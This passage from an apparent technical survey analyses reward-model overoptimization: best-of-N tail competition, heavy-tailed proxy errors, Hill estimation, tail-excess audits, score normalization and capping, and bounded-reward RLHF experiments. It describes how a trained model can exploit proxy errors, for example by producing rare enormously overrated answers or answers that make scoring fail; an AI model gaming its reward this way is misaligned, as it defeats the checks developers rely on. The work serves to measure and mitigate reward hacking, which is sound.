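Most of these results assume independent errors, but the errors of real reward models are probably not independent. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this dependence explains why optimizing against small reward models lowers true value even though the scores look light-tailed.

Normal errors are enough for failure if wrong answers have a wider spread of scores than right ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose right answers have normal scores with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and wrong answers have μ_w and σ_w. With n samples, the two maxima are roughly

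μ_c + σ_c·√(2·log n) and μ_w + σ_w·√(2·log n).

If right answers have the higher mean, they tend to win when n is small. If wrong answers have the larger standard deviation, they win when n is large, and accuracy eventually goes to zero. Setting the two expressions equal gives the turning point

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2·(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.3, the turning point is exp(1/0.18), or about 259 samples. It is very sensitive to the difference in standard deviations. With a difference of 0.5 it falls to about 7 samples, and with 0.2 it rises to about 268,000.

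Yano and colleagues describe n* as an approximate crossover rather than the exact best n. It came close to the best n in their simulations, but it can be far off. Suppose half the answers are right, right answers score 1 higher on average, and the scores have a standard deviation of 1 for right answers and 1.3 for wrong ones. Numerically integrating the formula for V(N) shows that accuracy peaks at about 71% near 15 samples. It falls to about 64% by n*, which is 259 samples here, so a developer who used n* as a stopping rule would stop too late. Accuracy drops below the 50% of a random draw only after a few thousand samples.

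Accuracy can also fall at first and later recover if wrong answers have the higher mean score but right answers have the larger variance. However, in the reward-model scores that Yano and colleagues examined, right answers had the higher mean and wrong answers often had the larger variance, a combination that eventually makes selection fail.

Gui and colleagues prove a similar result for true values on a continuous scale. If errors are normal but their spread depends on true value, selection converges to the true value at which the spread is widest. If the worst candidates have the most variable scores, best-of-N ends up choosing them. In one simulation with this failure, the proxy still ranked 83% of pairs correctly. Selection favors the widest spread because spread affects the log density through a term in s², where s is the score, while true value affects it only through a term in s, and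 the squared term dominates at extreme scores. A difference in how fast the tails fall outweighs even a difference in spread.

A proxy can be right on average for every true value and still have this problem. Kwa and colleagues take a standard normal true value V and add a normal error with variance 4 only when V lies between −1 and 1. Errors average zero at every V, but the highest scores come almost entirely from that middle band, so selection cannot raise true value above 1. They give the limit as 0, but the slope argument above puts it at 1. With independent normal errors, true value would grow without limit.

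Some forms of dependence are harmless. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, let true value and error be jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. The mean true value of candidates that score above m then grows as

m·(a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

If a is larger than b, the coefficient is positive whatever the covariance, so selecting harder keeps raising true value. They call this case benign because true value rises, even though its correlation with the score among the selected candidates goes to zero. Without this condition on the variances, the coefficient can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −0.25, and stricter selection steadily lowers true value.

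When errors are heavy-tailed and depend on true value, selecting for high scores can do worse than a random draw. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* constructs errors that have mean zero and the same finite variance at every true value, but heavier tails where true value is lower. As selection tightens, the expected true value of what is selected falls toward minus infinity.

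Majka and El-Mhamdi give a second example, in which true value is never negative and averages 1, and large errors occur mainly on candidates whose true value is close to zero. The mean true value of candidates scoring above m falls roughly as m^(−α). They point out that it falls faster when the tail is lighter, the opposite of the pattern under independence. But this comparison holds the threshold fixed, and fewer candidates pass it when the tail is lighter. In their example, the share of candidates above m falls at exactly the same rate as their mean true value. The top 1 in N candidates therefore have a mean true value of about 1/N whatever the tail index, so a developer who draws a fixed number of candidates would gain nothing from a heavier tail.

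### Why best-of-N is milder than KL-penalized training

Best-of-N can make any answer at most N times as frequent as before, while a KL penalty sets no such limit. In the second row of the KL table, a set of answers becomes about 75,000 times as frequent at a divergence of 0.0034. In the running example, best-of-1,000 raises the winner's expected error by roughly 70 points, and its KL divergence from the starting model is log N − (N − 1)/N, or 5.9. Training could in principle gain 100 points at less than a thousandth of that divergence.

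Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, bound the expected proxy score of the best-of-N winner. They assume that the chance of a score beyond t is at most 2·exp(−(t/K)^θ) for some scale K. Such tails are heavy when θ is below 1, but still fall faster than any power law. Under this assumption, the winner's expected score grows no faster than (log N)^(1/θ). They conclude that best-of-N avoids the severe failure that KL-penalized training can suffer.

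The bound does not cover power laws or lognormal errors. At θ = 0.5, increasing N from 1,000 to a million candidates multiplies (log N)^(1/θ) by 4. In the running example, the same increase multiplies the largest error by 100.

It also limits only the proxy score, not the true value. For tails of the form exp(−(t/K)^θ) with θ below 1, the slope of the log density goes to zero, so Gui and colleagues group them with power laws, where selection with independent errors ends up no better than a random draw. The two results are compatible because the winner's score can rise slowly while its true value returns to the average. A moderate score is therefore no evidence that selection is still helping.

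As a remedy for training, Zhang and colleagues propose replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in frequency more heavily. For order q above 1 it is

(1/(q − 1))·log E[(P/Q)^(q−1)],

where P and Q are the probabilities of an answer under the new and the starting model, and the mean is over answers from the new model. They prove that under their tail assumption a fixed limit on this divergence also limits the expected proxy score. In their experiments, higher orders improved the agreement between the proxy and a reference reward, compared with KL.

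For power-law errors, the three rows of the KL table have Rényi divergences of 5.5, 3.3 and 1.2 at order 2, so the divergence needed to gain 100 points still goes to zero as the errors become rarer and larger. A limit on the Rényi divergence of order q keeps the expected score finite only if the tail index is above q/(q − 1). The running example has an index of 1.5, so the order must be greater than 3.

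## Measuring the tails of proxy errors

How well averaging and selection work depends on the far ends of the error distribution, and a developer can observe those only by comparing scores with true values. The measurement has four steps:

1. Draw candidates from the model that the developer will select from or train, and obtain a trusted label for each one, such as an expert's rating or the result of running a program against tests.
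2. For each proxy, subtract the label from the score to get the error.
3. Examine the upper and lower tails separately.
4. Count how often several proxies make an extreme error on the same candidate.

### From labels to errors

The choice of model matters because a proxy can rank one model's answers well and another's badly. Gui and colleagues found this when they used the reward model Eurus-RM-7B to score answers to Python programming problems. Among Llama 3 8B's programs, the top-scoring eighth were correct 13 percentage points more often than average, but among Claude 3 Haiku's, the top-scoring eighth were correct 13 points less often than average. Training also changes the model, so a developer who trains against the proxies needs new labels as training proceeds.

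Mistakes in the labels look like mistakes in the proxy. If an expert marks a good answer 30 points too low, an accurate proxy appears to overrate it by 30 points. Only a few candidates lie in the tails, so a second expert can usually check all their labels.

Many tasks have only right and wrong answers, and subtracting a label of 0 or 1 from a reward model's score gives a number with no clear meaning. The developer can instead study the scores of wrong answers separately. Wrong answers all have the same true value, so their scores differ only because of errors, and the upper tail of the scores has the same shape as the upper tail of the errors. Right answers need their own analysis, because their errors may be distributed differently.

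Reversing the sign of every error allows the same tools to be used on the lower tail. The same proxy can have a longer right tail on one task and a longer left tail on another. Yano and colleagues report the ratio of right tail to left tail for wrong answers scored by one Skywork reward model. The ratio was 0.71 on grade-school math problems answered by Llama 3 8B and 1.3 on harder math problems answered by Pythia-12B.

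### Two plots

A log-survival plot shows, on a logarithmic scale, the share of errors above each value x. Exponential tails give a straight line, normal tails bend downward, and heavy tails flatten out. When errors are independent of true value, the slope far to the right determines which of the three outcomes of selection applies. Gui and colleagues therefore recommend drawing this plot for wrong answers before choosing the number of candidates.

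If the horizontal axis is logarithmic too, a power law gives a straight line with slope −α. In the running example, 10,000 labeled candidates would include about 100 errors above 10 points, 35 above 20, 12 or 13 above 40, and 3 above 100. Each doubling of x divides the count by about 2.8, so α is log 2.8/log 2, or about 1.5. The far end of the line depends on very few candidates, so another sample of the same size could easily contain one error above 100 points, or six. Over a short range, a lognormal tail can also look almost straight, although its variance is finite.

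A quantile plot compares the errors with a reference distribution by pairing each error with the reference value at the same rank. Among 1,000 errors, for example, the tenth largest is paired with the value that draws from the reference exceed 1% of the time. If the two distributions have the same shape, the plotted pairs lie on a straight line.

An upward bend at the right of a Q-Q plot with a normal reference shows only that the tail is heavier than normal, which is also true of Laplace errors. An exponential reference is more informative because heavy tails are defined by comparison with exponentials. With that reference, the curve for a heavy tail keeps getting steeper, while the curve for a normal tail bends downward.

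### The Hill estimator

The Hill estimator turns the largest errors into an estimate of the tail index. Sort the errors from largest to smallest as x₁, x₂ and so on, choose a number k, and use the next error, x₍ₖ₊₁₎, as the cut-off. Then

1/α ≈ (1/k) · [log(x₁/x₍ₖ₊₁₎) + log(x₂/x₍ₖ₊₁₎) + … + log(xₖ/x₍ₖ₊₁₎)].

If errors follow a power law above a cut-off u, an error x that exceeds u has probability e^(−αs) of also exceeding u·e^s. The logarithm of x/u therefore has an exponential distribution with mean 1/α, so the formula estimates 1/α by averaging k such logarithms.

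Suppose the six largest errors are 60, 30, 24, 18, 15 and 12 points, and k is 5. The ratios of the first five to the cut-off of 12 are 5, 2.5, 2, 1.5 and 1.25, and their logarithms are 1.61, 0.92, 0.69, 0.41 and 0.22. The logarithms average 0.77, so the estimated tail index is 1/0.77, or 1.30.

Five errors are far too few to rely on. Even if the power law holds exactly above 12 points, the 95% confidence interval for α runs from 0.4 to 2.7, so the mean might not exist or the variance might be finite. If the largest error had been 600 instead of 60, the estimate of α would have been 0.81. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) gives the standard error for large k as 1/√k of the quantity being estimated. Telling an index of 1.5 from one of 2 takes about 40 errors beyond the cut-off. If the power law describes only the top 1% of errors, collecting those 40 takes about 4,000 labeled candidates.

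A small cut-off k makes the estimate noisy, while a large k includes ordinary errors that do not follow the power law. The usual remedy is a Hill plot, which shows the estimate for every k. If the tail follows a power law, the plot should have a fairly flat stretch.

The formula returns a number even when the tail doesn't follow a power law. For Laplace errors of which 1% exceed 10 points, a large sample gives an estimated index of about 4.8 with the cut-off at 10 points and 8.7 with the cut-off at 20. The estimate keeps rising with the cut-off because an exponential tail has no finite index, but anyone who tried only one cut-off would get a plausible number and no sign of the problem.

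A constant offset also changes the estimated index. If the proxy in the worked example added 10 points to every answer, the errors would be 70, 40, 34, 28, 25 and 22, and the index would rise from 1.30 to 1.95. The developer should therefore subtract the proxy's median error on each question before using the formula, and record that offset separately.

The tail index has little practical meaning for a judge whose errors cannot exceed 10 points. Counting how often the judge errs by more than, say, 5 points is more useful.

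### Scores are a poor substitute for errors

The tail of the scores is not a substitute for the tail of the errors, though scores are easier to get than labels. A score is the sum of true value and error, and its tail does not show which part is responsible. Extreme scores can belong to exceptionally good candidates. Scores can also be light-tailed when the errors are heavy-tailed. For example, a judge limited to a scale from 0 to 10 always has light-tailed scores, but if true value has no such limits and the judge gives a 7 to a few answers that would cause enormous harm, its errors on those answers are enormous.

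Kwa and colleagues treat light-tailed scores as strong but not conclusive evidence of light-tailed errors, because heavy-tailed true values and errors could combine into a light-tailed score. They consider this unlikely in practice.

### How often extreme errors coincide

To estimate tail dependence between two proxies, choose a small share q and mark each proxy's largest errors, so that each has nq marked candidates out of n. The estimate is

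number of candidates marked for both proxies / nq.

With 10,000 labeled candidates and q at 1%, each proxy has 100 marked candidates. If the errors are independent, about one candidate will be marked for both proxies. If 30 candidates are marked for both, the estimated tail dependence is 0.30, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.21 to 0.39.

One value of q is not enough, because different kinds of dependence can look alike at moderate values of q. The next table compares three pairs of proxies. The second pair has normal errors with a correlation of 0.5, within the range that Acharya and colleagues report for judges. The third pair has independent errors except on 1 candidate in 1,000, where a fault gives both proxies their largest errors.

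| Share marked (q) | Independent errors | Normal errors, correlation 0.5 | Rare shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 10% | 32% | 11% |
| Top 1% | 1% | 13% | 11% |
| Top 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% | 100% |

The pair with the shared fault looks almost independent at the 10% level, but its two proxies always fail together at the 0.1% level. For the normal pair, the overlap shrinks toward zero as the errors become more extreme, so combining the proxies protects best against the largest errors.

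For a panel of five, it also helps to count the candidates that three or more proxies overrate by a large amount, since three are enough to move the median. In the running example, three or more proxies overrate a candidate by more than 10 points about once in 100,000 candidates, so two such candidates among 10,000 would be strong evidence that the errors are not independent.

All these counts must use the proxies' errors, not their scores. Two accurate proxies will often give their highest scores to the same candidates because those candidates are good, so matching high scores are not enough to identify a shared error.

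### How many labels a rare error needs

If 1 candidate in 1,000 has an extreme error, labeling 1,000 random candidates has a 37% chance of finding no such errors (0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37). The table shows how more demanding aims require more labels.

| Aim, for errors that occur once in 1,000 candidates | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| See at least one, with 95% probability | 3,000 |
| Estimate their frequency to within 50% | 15,000 |
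| Tell a tail index of 1.5 from 2 | 40,000 |
| Estimate a tail dependence of 0.3 to within 0.1 | 80,000 |

The calculations assume that candidate answers are independent. Answers to the same question often share a flaw, so 50 extreme errors on one awkward question may provide little more information than one error. Gui and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole questions, with all their answers, when they calculate uncertainty.

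A developer can get by with fewer expert labels by choosing which candidates to label. Suppose the proxies score 100,000 candidates, and experts label the 1,000 that one proxy scored highest plus a random 1,000 of the rest. Each label in the random group represents 99 candidates, so it needs a weight of 99 in any estimate. Labeling the top 1,000 finds the overratings that matter most for selection, because they push candidates to the top. It can miss a terrible answer that the proxy rates as average, but such an answer is unlikely to be selected. To measure the lower tail, the experts would label the lowest-scoring candidates instead.

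### What measurements of reward models have found

Kwa and colleagues made an early attempt to measure these tails in 2024, using scores without labels. They had the reward model Starling 7B-alpha score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores were close to normal, the exponential quantile plot bent downward, and the Hill plot did not stabilize. The same reward model also scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, with ambiguous results. One outlier in the exponential plot was possible evidence of a heavy tail, while the Hill estimate was about 0.20 at higher values and fluctuated at lower ones. If that figure is 1/α, the tail index α would be about 5. They also searched for sequences with unusually high rewards and found only small gains. These results cover few reward models, all from 2024 or earlier, and do not measure errors directly.

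Yano and colleagues had correctness labels and far larger pools, with 10,000 answers per problem, and they used six reward models. For one set of math problems, they fitted nine families of curves to the scores of right and wrong answers separately. For wrong answers scored by the Skywork model, a normal curve passed a goodness-of-fit test on 9% of problems. Student's t-distribution, which allows heavy tails, also passed on 9%, while a skewed normal curve passed on 41%. For this model, at least, the main departure from normality was asymmetry, not heavy tails on both sides.

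The larger concern in their data is the wider spread of wrong answers, which can make selection fail even when errors are normal. A developer who checked only for heavy tails would therefore miss it. In 71% of the cases they examined, wrong answers had the larger spread and right answers had the higher mean.

### The tail excess audit

Gui and colleagues avoid estimating a tail index and measure directly whether the highest-scoring candidates are better than average. Their tail excess is

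(mean true value of the top-scoring share) − (mean true value of all candidates).

In terms of Q(u), the mean true value at score rank u, this is

T = (1/(1 − τ)) · ∫ (Q(u) − E[V]) du, taken over u from τ to 1,

where 1 − τ is the share of candidates counted as the top. Suppose a question has 32 answers, 16 of them right, but only one of the four highest-scoring answers is right. The tail excess is 0.25 − 0.50, or −0.25, so choosing among those four would be worse than choosing at random. Like the choice of the best-of-N winner, the tail excess depends only on ranks.

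They applied this to a public dataset with 32 answers per question from each of four language models. The dataset covers five tasks (math, graduate-level science, general knowledge, programming and following instructions). 13 learned reward models scored the answers, which gives 65 combinations of task and reward model. The tail excess of the top four answers, averaged over questions, was negative in six combinations, all in programming.

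Selecting from more candidates clearly reduced accuracy for four of the six. With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at 2 candidates and had dropped by 5.9 percentage points at 32. With the other three, picking a program at random was better than selecting by score. The drop from 1 candidate to 32 was 7.6 points for Nemotron-340B, 16.5 for Starling-7B and 17.1 for InternLM2-7B. The evidence for the remaining two was weaker. The top-scoring wrong programs tended to look polished. They were about 13% longer and more likely to parse and to include documentation, though Gui and colleagues do not claim that these features caused the high scores.

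The audit also produces a limit on the number of candidates. To avoid choosing and testing the limit on the same data, Gui and colleagues use cross-fitting:

1. Split the questions into two halves.
2. Calculate the tail excess on the first half. If it is negative, find the number of candidates, from 1 to 32, that gives the highest accuracy there. Otherwise keep 32.
3. Measure the accuracy of that choice on the second half.
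4. Swap the halves and repeat.

On the six combinations with a negative tail excess, the limit raised accuracy by 9.2 percentage points compared with always using 32 candidates. The average gain over all 65 combinations was 0.85 points. A softer rule, which picks answers at random but favors higher-ranked ones, gained 9.2 and 0.68 points respectively, so the case for a hard limit over a soft rule is weak.

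Tail excess was a good predictor of where a limit would help. When a case where the limit clearly helped was paired with one where it did not, the first had the worse tail excess 98% of the time. But ordinary ranking accuracy, the share of right–wrong pairs that a reward model orders correctly, achieved 97%, and the difference could be due to chance. A measure based only on the spread of the highest scores achieved 36%, no better than guessing. In this dataset, then, the measures that used labels predicted much better than the one that did not, and it mattered much less whether the developer used the labels to check the top of the ranking or the whole of it.

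A separate experiment used 256 answers to each of the 500 problems in the MATH-500 benchmark. With the question in the input, none of four reward models showed a statistically clear decline in accuracy. When Gui and colleagues gave the Tulu-3 8B reward model only the answer, accuracy peaked at 4 candidates and had fallen by 6.0 percentage points at 256. The tail excess of its top 1% changed from +5.4 points to −3.1.

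With a placeholder in place of the question and the usual conversation format, the clear decline disappeared and the tail excess was +4.9 points, so the missing question alone does not explain the decline. The failing version had also presented the answer as if a user had written it, and this unusual format may have contributed. A change in how a developer prepares the input can therefore damage the top of a ranking, so the audit should use exactly the same input format as the final system.

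### Setting caution from scores alone

Two methods try to adjust selection for each question without labels. Yano and colleagues fit two overlapping normal curves to the scores and assume that the one with the higher mean represents right answers. They stop sampling when the other curve is wide enough to dominate the highest scores. In their data, the assumption would be false in 11% of cases, where wrong answers had the higher mean.

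With one reward model from the Allen Institute for AI and a limit of 8,192 answers per problem, this rule cut sampling by 32% and raised overall accuracy from 34.3% to 35.0%. On the problems where selection eventually failed, it raised accuracy from 5.7% to 11.6%. Stopping at 32 answers would have given 19.0% on those problems, so the rule recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to oversampling.

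Best-of-Tails, the method of Hsu and colleagues, uses the Hill estimator to decide how strongly to favor high scores. It first rescales the scores r to lie between 0 and 1. It then applies the Hill formula to 1/(1 − r), which becomes very large as a score approaches the maximum. The result, κ, is the average of log((1 − cut-off score)/(1 − r)) over the top √N of N answers. A setting a then follows from

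a = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀),

where κ₀ is the median κ across questions. The method picks an answer at random with probability proportional to

[1 + (a − 1)·r/λ]^(1/(a − 1)).

The weights are exponential and strongly favor the top scores when a is near 1, but they are linear and favor them much less when a is 2. With λ at 0.1, an answer that scores 0.9 is 55 times as likely to win as one that scores 0.5 when a is near 1, but only 1.7 times as likely when a is 2. On a question with the median κ, a is 1.5 and the ratio is 2.5.

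Hsu and colleagues call a distribution heavy-tailed when many scores lie close to the maximum, which is different from having heavy-tailed errors. Scores may cluster near the maximum because a reward model overrates bad answers, or because the question is easy and most answers are good. The tail estimate cannot distinguish these cases, and it depends on the maximum score the developer assumes.

They tested Best-of-Tails on math and multiple-choice problems with three language models, four reward models and up to 1,024 answers per question. They also tested it on open-ended requests with a fourth language model. They report that plain best-of-N eventually lost accuracy, that selection that was always cautious stopped improving early, and that Best-of-Tails generally did better than both. They show these comparisons as curves and don't state the size of the gains.

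They also acknowledge that the Hill estimate can be noisy with fewer than 50 answers and misleading when scores form several clusters, which may happen when right and wrong answers score differently. With 50 answers, the estimate uses the top 7 and has a standard error of about 38%. With 1,024, it uses the top 32, and the standard error is still 18%.

### Errors too rare for the pool

All these measurements have the same limit as extrapolating a best-of-N curve. A pool of m candidates cannot rule out a fault much rarer than one in m. Fitting a power law to the visible errors does not solve this, because a rare fault, such as a parser returning a number outside the scale, may not follow the same curve.

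The labels do limit how common an unseen fault can be. If none of n random candidates shows the fault, its true frequency is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. After 10,000 labels without a fault, the frequency could still be as high as 1 in 3,300. If a developer then draws 20 candidates per question, up to 0.6% of questions could have at least one candidate with a faulty score. With 1,000 candidates per question, up to 26% could.

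## Putting scores on one scale, handling missing scores and setting caps

Combining proxies only makes sense if their scores are on the same scale, and often they aren't. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". The reward model Skywork V1 gave answers scores such as −1.3 and −21.9, while all of ArmoRM's scores lay between 0.031 and 0.084. With scores like these, the minimum is always Skywork's score, and Skywork almost entirely determines the ranking by the mean.

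Judges that share a scale can still differ in severity. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models score 977 Portuguese exam essays from 0 to 1,000. The harshest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points on average, yet every judge's correlation with human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56. Adding a constant to a judge's scores doesn't change the correlation, so a developer who checks only correlations will not notice a difference in severity.

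### How a harsh judge decides every minimum

Suppose three judges have typical scores of 3, 6 and 9. The table shows their scores for two answers, first as given and then after subtracting each judge's typical score.

| | Harsh judge | Middle judge | Lenient judge | Mean | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Answer B | 4 | 5 | 10 | 6.33 | 5 | 4 |
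| Answer A, adjusted | +2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Answer B, adjusted | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0.33 | +1 | −1 |

With the original scores, the minimum is the harsh judge's score and the median is the middle judge's, so each rule uses only one judge's score. Both rules choose answer A before the adjustment and answer B after it. The mean chooses B in both cases.

The mean is sensitive to differences in spread between scores. This matters in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a training method that compares several answers to the same question by subtracting their mean reward and dividing by their standard deviation. *CorrGRPO* (2026) and *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) both point out that if developers add several rewards before this step, the reward with the largest numerical range can dominate. *GDPO* (2026) proposes normalizing each reward separately before adding them.

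### Four ways to a common scale

The next table applies four methods to one judge's scores for five candidates. The last score is a large overrating.

| Original score | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and standard deviation | −0.57 | −0.52 | −0.48 | −0.43 | 2.00 |
| Median and interquartile range | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 26.5 |
| Rank (share of other candidates below) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
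| Calibration to expert labels 4, 6, 8, 7 and 3 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

**Mean and standard deviation.** Standardizing subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Here the score of 60 inflates the standard deviation so much that the other four candidates' scores become almost equal. In a group of n candidates, no score can be more than √(n−1) standard deviations above the mean, so the method limits extreme scores, but only by shrinking the differences between the judge's other scores.

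A larger sample does not reliably solve the problem if the variance is infinite. In the running example, about 6% of samples of 1,000 candidates contain an error above 300 points. If the other scores have a standard deviation of 3, one such error raises the standard deviation to about 10, which cuts that proxy's influence on ordinary comparisons by two thirds. With five proxies, there is a 26% chance that this happens to at least one.

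Afrin and Shihab estimate each judge's mean and standard deviation on candidates held out from selection, training and evaluation. *Quark Medical Alignment* fixes both numbers before training begins, because running estimates fluctuate as the model changes. But fixed estimates remove the √(n−1) limit, so a new error of 300 points would count as 100 standard deviations if the estimated standard deviation was 3.

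**Median and interquartile range.** The interquartile range is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. A few extreme scores barely affect it, so the ordinary candidates keep their spacing. But the extreme score stays at 26.5, so this method needs a cap if the aggregator is the mean. The method also fails when the middle half of a judge's scores are identical, because the range is then zero. This can happen with real judges. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that their ratings cluster near the top of the scale and often tie.

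If scores are converted to **ranks**, a score of 60 counts no more than a score of 9 with the same rank would. But all gaps become equal, so a trivial preference counts as much as a strong one. Afrin and Shihab warn that converting scores to ranks does not by itself justify adding them across judges, since one step in rank can mean different things for different judges. Ranking answers within one question also hides whether they are good or bad overall, which matters when comparing answers to different questions but not when choosing among answers to the same one.

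**Calibration to labels.** Isotonic regression fits the non-decreasing curve that best predicts trusted labels from a judge's scores. In the table, the expert gave the highest-scoring candidate only a 3. Because the curve cannot fall, it assigns the last three candidates the average of their labels, (8 + 7 + 3)/3 = 6. The curve flattens where higher scores no longer indicate better answers, which protects against overrating but creates ties.

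If a judge's scores are only weakly related to the labels, isotonic regression pulls them toward the average label. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used 330 expert scores to calibrate a panel of judges. Calibration removed the average offset but reduced the gap between the best and worst diagnostic models from 29% to 13%. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) adapts quantile matching to language-model judges. This method maps each percentile of a judge's scores to the same percentile of the human scores. It gives the judge's scores the same spread as the human scores, but it would do so even if the judge scored at random.

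Calibration needs fewer labels than measuring tails does. Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 human-scored essays were enough to remove most of the error that calibration could correct. In the worst case, calibration reduced the share of essays wrongly failed at a pass mark from 56% to 10%. It did not remove the judges' disagreements about particular essays. A larger panel also needs more labels for calibration and validation, as *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) stresses.

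With so few labels, the calibration curve may have no data on extreme scores, so the developer has to decide how the curve continues above the highest labeled score. Keeping it flat there is safer than extending its slope.

A single calibration curve per judge cannot remove the question-specific offsets that Afrin and Shihab describe. To remove them when choosing among many answers to one question, the developer can subtract each judge's median score for that question. Calibration can also go out of date. All five model changes that Sunkavalli tested changed how severely the judge scored, by up to 133 points, and rescoring the same 20 essays was enough to detect four of them.

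### Failed scores are missing scores

A pipeline can create extreme errors unrelated to a judge's opinion, such as the zeros that Acharya and colleagues recorded for unreadable output. Across 13 judges, the average failure rate was 0.59% on the HelpSteer 2 benchmark and 3.38% on HelpSteer 3, where the smallest judge reached 33%. On the UltraFeedback benchmark, the rate was 0.0% for every judge.

The meaning of a zero depends on the scale. It is the worst possible score on HelpSteer 2's scale from 0 to 4, but on HelpSteer 3's scale from −4 to 4, which compares two answers, it means the answers are equally good.

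If zero is the lowest score, failures create a heavy concentration of errors at the bottom of the scale. If five judges each fail independently at the average HelpSteer 3 rate, at least one fails on 16% of candidates, and the minimum for those candidates is zero. At the average HelpSteer 2 rate, this happens for 2.9% of candidates.

Recording a failed scoring call as zero can also overrate an answer. Both Skywork scores quoted above are negative, so an answer whose call failed would score higher than either. Training on such scores would reward the model for answers that make the scoring fail.

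A failed score should count as missing, because it shows that the scoring process broke down and is weak evidence about the answer. A score outside the scale should also count as missing, because clipping a mistaken 60 to 10 on a ten-point scale would turn a parsing error into a perfect score. Sunkavalli instead moved off-scale values to the nearest allowed score, which is reasonable when a judge gives 100 on a scale that allows only 80 or 120.

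The first remedy is to run the judge again or fix the output format. Sunkavalli asked for short structured output in more than 110,000 calls and could parse all of it. If a judge keeps failing, the developer can leave it out. *VoirDire* (2026) keeps only judges with valid scores on more than 70% of items, which would exclude a judge with a 33% failure rate. It then drops every item for which any remaining judge has no valid score.

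Dropping items with missing scores is acceptable in an evaluation, but a developer who does this when choosing among candidates may lose good ones. Combining only the remaining scores can inflate the result, because the missing judge may be the harsh one. If three judges typically give 3, 6 and 9, losing the harsh judge raises a typical candidate's mean from 6 to 7.5.

Putting the judges on one scale first largely removes this advantage for the mean, but not for the minimum. The lowest of four scores tends to be higher than the lowest of five, by 0.13 standard deviations on average if the scores are independent and normal. Using the same judges for every answer to a question avoids this problem, but a judge that fails 3.38% of the time would fail at least once on half of all questions with 20 candidates. Retrying is therefore worth the extra calls. Developers should also check whether certain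 kinds of answers cause failures, because selection and training could then favor those answers.

### Capping before or after combining

A cap replaces every score above a limit B with B. Winsorizing sets such limits from the data, often at both ends, for example at the 1st and 99th percentiles. It keeps every score in the calculation, whereas trimming drops the extreme ones.

A cap of B points above each proxy's typical score keeps any one proxy from raising an average of n proxies by more than B/n, as a limited scale does. In the running example, a cap of 20 points lets one proxy raise the average of five by at most 4 points. Ignoring errors below 10 points, a typical candidate's average can be more than 10 points too high only if at least three proxies make large errors. With independent errors, this happens at most about once in 100,000 candidates, compared with once in 224 without the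 cap. If all five proxies make the same error, the average can still rise by 20 points.

Scores have to be capped before they are averaged. Suppose one answer receives scores of 6, 7, 7, 8 and 60, and another receives five 9s.

| | First answer | Second answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 17.6 | 9 | First |
| Each score capped at 10, then averaged | 7.6 | 9 | Second |
| Averaged, then capped at 10 | 10 | 9 | First |

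If every proxy has the same cap, capping before or after combining gives the same result for the minimum and for the median of an odd number of proxies. For example, capping these scores at 10 gives the first answer a median of 7 either way.

Capping the combined score can change which candidate wins best-of-N only by creating ties. If several candidates reach the cap and the developer picks one at random, the procedure amounts to keeping every candidate above a threshold. This gains little under independent power-law errors when the threshold is high.

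A cap on the combined score does change training, because training depends on the expected score. In the earlier KL example, a model gained 100 points by producing errors above 100,000 points once in 3,000 answers. If no score can exceed 100, the same change adds at most 100/3,000, or 0.033 points, which is less than the penalty of 0.034 at β = 10. More generally, for scores between 0 and B, Pinsker's inequality limits the increase in the mean to B·√(KL/2), which goes to zero as the divergence does.

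Kwa and colleagues say a bounded or light-tailed reward can prevent the failure they describe. The bound must apply to each answer's reward. If a developer instead applies a bounded function to the average reward over all answers, a model can get close to the maximum by making a few errors enormous, while barely diverging from the starting model. Near-optimal models would then be about as good as the starting model.

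Saturating transformations flatten high scores gradually instead of cutting them off at a limit. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), always lies between 0 and 1. The logarithm has no upper limit, but it turns a power-law tail into an exponential one. That may not be enough for a small panel. For example, averaging the logarithms of 6, 7, 7, 8 and 60 and converting back gives 10.7, which is still higher than the result for five scores of 9.

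### Experiments with bounded rewards

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) made the widest comparison in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. They trained the small language model Gemma2-2B with a single reward model and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Another language model then compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's, with an adjustment for length. An unchanged model would win 50% of the time.

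| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Original score | 0.1% |
| Standardized by running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Clipped at one running standard deviation from the running mean | 0% |
| Log-sigmoid, limited above but not below | 47.6% |
| Rescaled to 0–1 by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the score minus a reference answer's score | 70.8% |

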